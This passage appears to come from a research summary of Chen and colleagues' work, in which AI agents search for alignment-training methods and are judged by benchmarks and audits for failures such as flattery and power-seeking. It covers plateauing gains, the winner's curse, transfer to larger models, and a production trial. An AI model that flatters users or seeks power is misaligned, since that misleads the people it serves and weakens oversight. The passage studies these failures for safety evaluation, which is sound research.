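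Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations for the apparent levelling off. Once a method satisfies the benchmarks, they may be no help in improving it further. The small target models may already be close to the safest behaviour they can reach with 30 minutes of training. Or the gains may not be levelling off at all. If each doubling of the benchmark score brings the same audit gain, then going from 10% to 20% of the gap closed helps as much as going from 40% to 80%, and the curve appears to flatten on a linear scale. The first explanation suggests using more varied benchmarks, the second suggests using larger models or training for longer, and the third suggests letting the agents continue.

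The winner's curse may also contribute, since luck on the benchmarks would widen the top method's lead over middle-ranked methods without improving its audit result. Rescoring the leading methods on new questions would show how much of that lead remains.

Another experiment suggests that benchmark scores don't reliably predict which good methods will do best in an audit. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches but allowed only methods that a judge model considered surprising. On flattery, the new winner had a higher benchmark score than the original winner but a worse audit score, hardly better than the untrained model's. On power-seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the new winner did much better in the audit.

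*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when the search improved the research agent itself. The agents were chosen on a mixed set of tasks, then tested on four benchmarks that had no influence on the choice. The gains carried over to these benchmarks, and some of the largest were in weather forecasting, which was not among the selection tasks. But among the strongest agents, later versions did not always do better than earlier ones on a given held-out benchmark.

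### Larger models

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues reran the selected method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted, and in the audits the trained models were at least as safe as the untrained ones.

This is the study's most direct evidence of transfer to other models. It covers ten failures, so it is broader than the weak-to-strong trial, but it includes only one method per failure. A size ratio also doesn't show how different two models are, since both may belong to the same family. The original models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the larger models had at most about 33 billion, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have. Chen and colleagues also chose original models that often showed the failure, to leave room for improvement. A method may help much less with a model that rarely fails.

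Agents also worked on larger models, but they tuned their methods directly on those models. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using Petri scores for ten kinds of harm as the target. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These results show that the search works on models of that size, but they provide no evidence of transfer, because both the model and the audit belonged to the calibration set.

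In the trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. But the 65% is the best result on the audit that guided the search, so it may be inflated, and a different audit could show a wider difference. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which an early version of a model would normally still go through.
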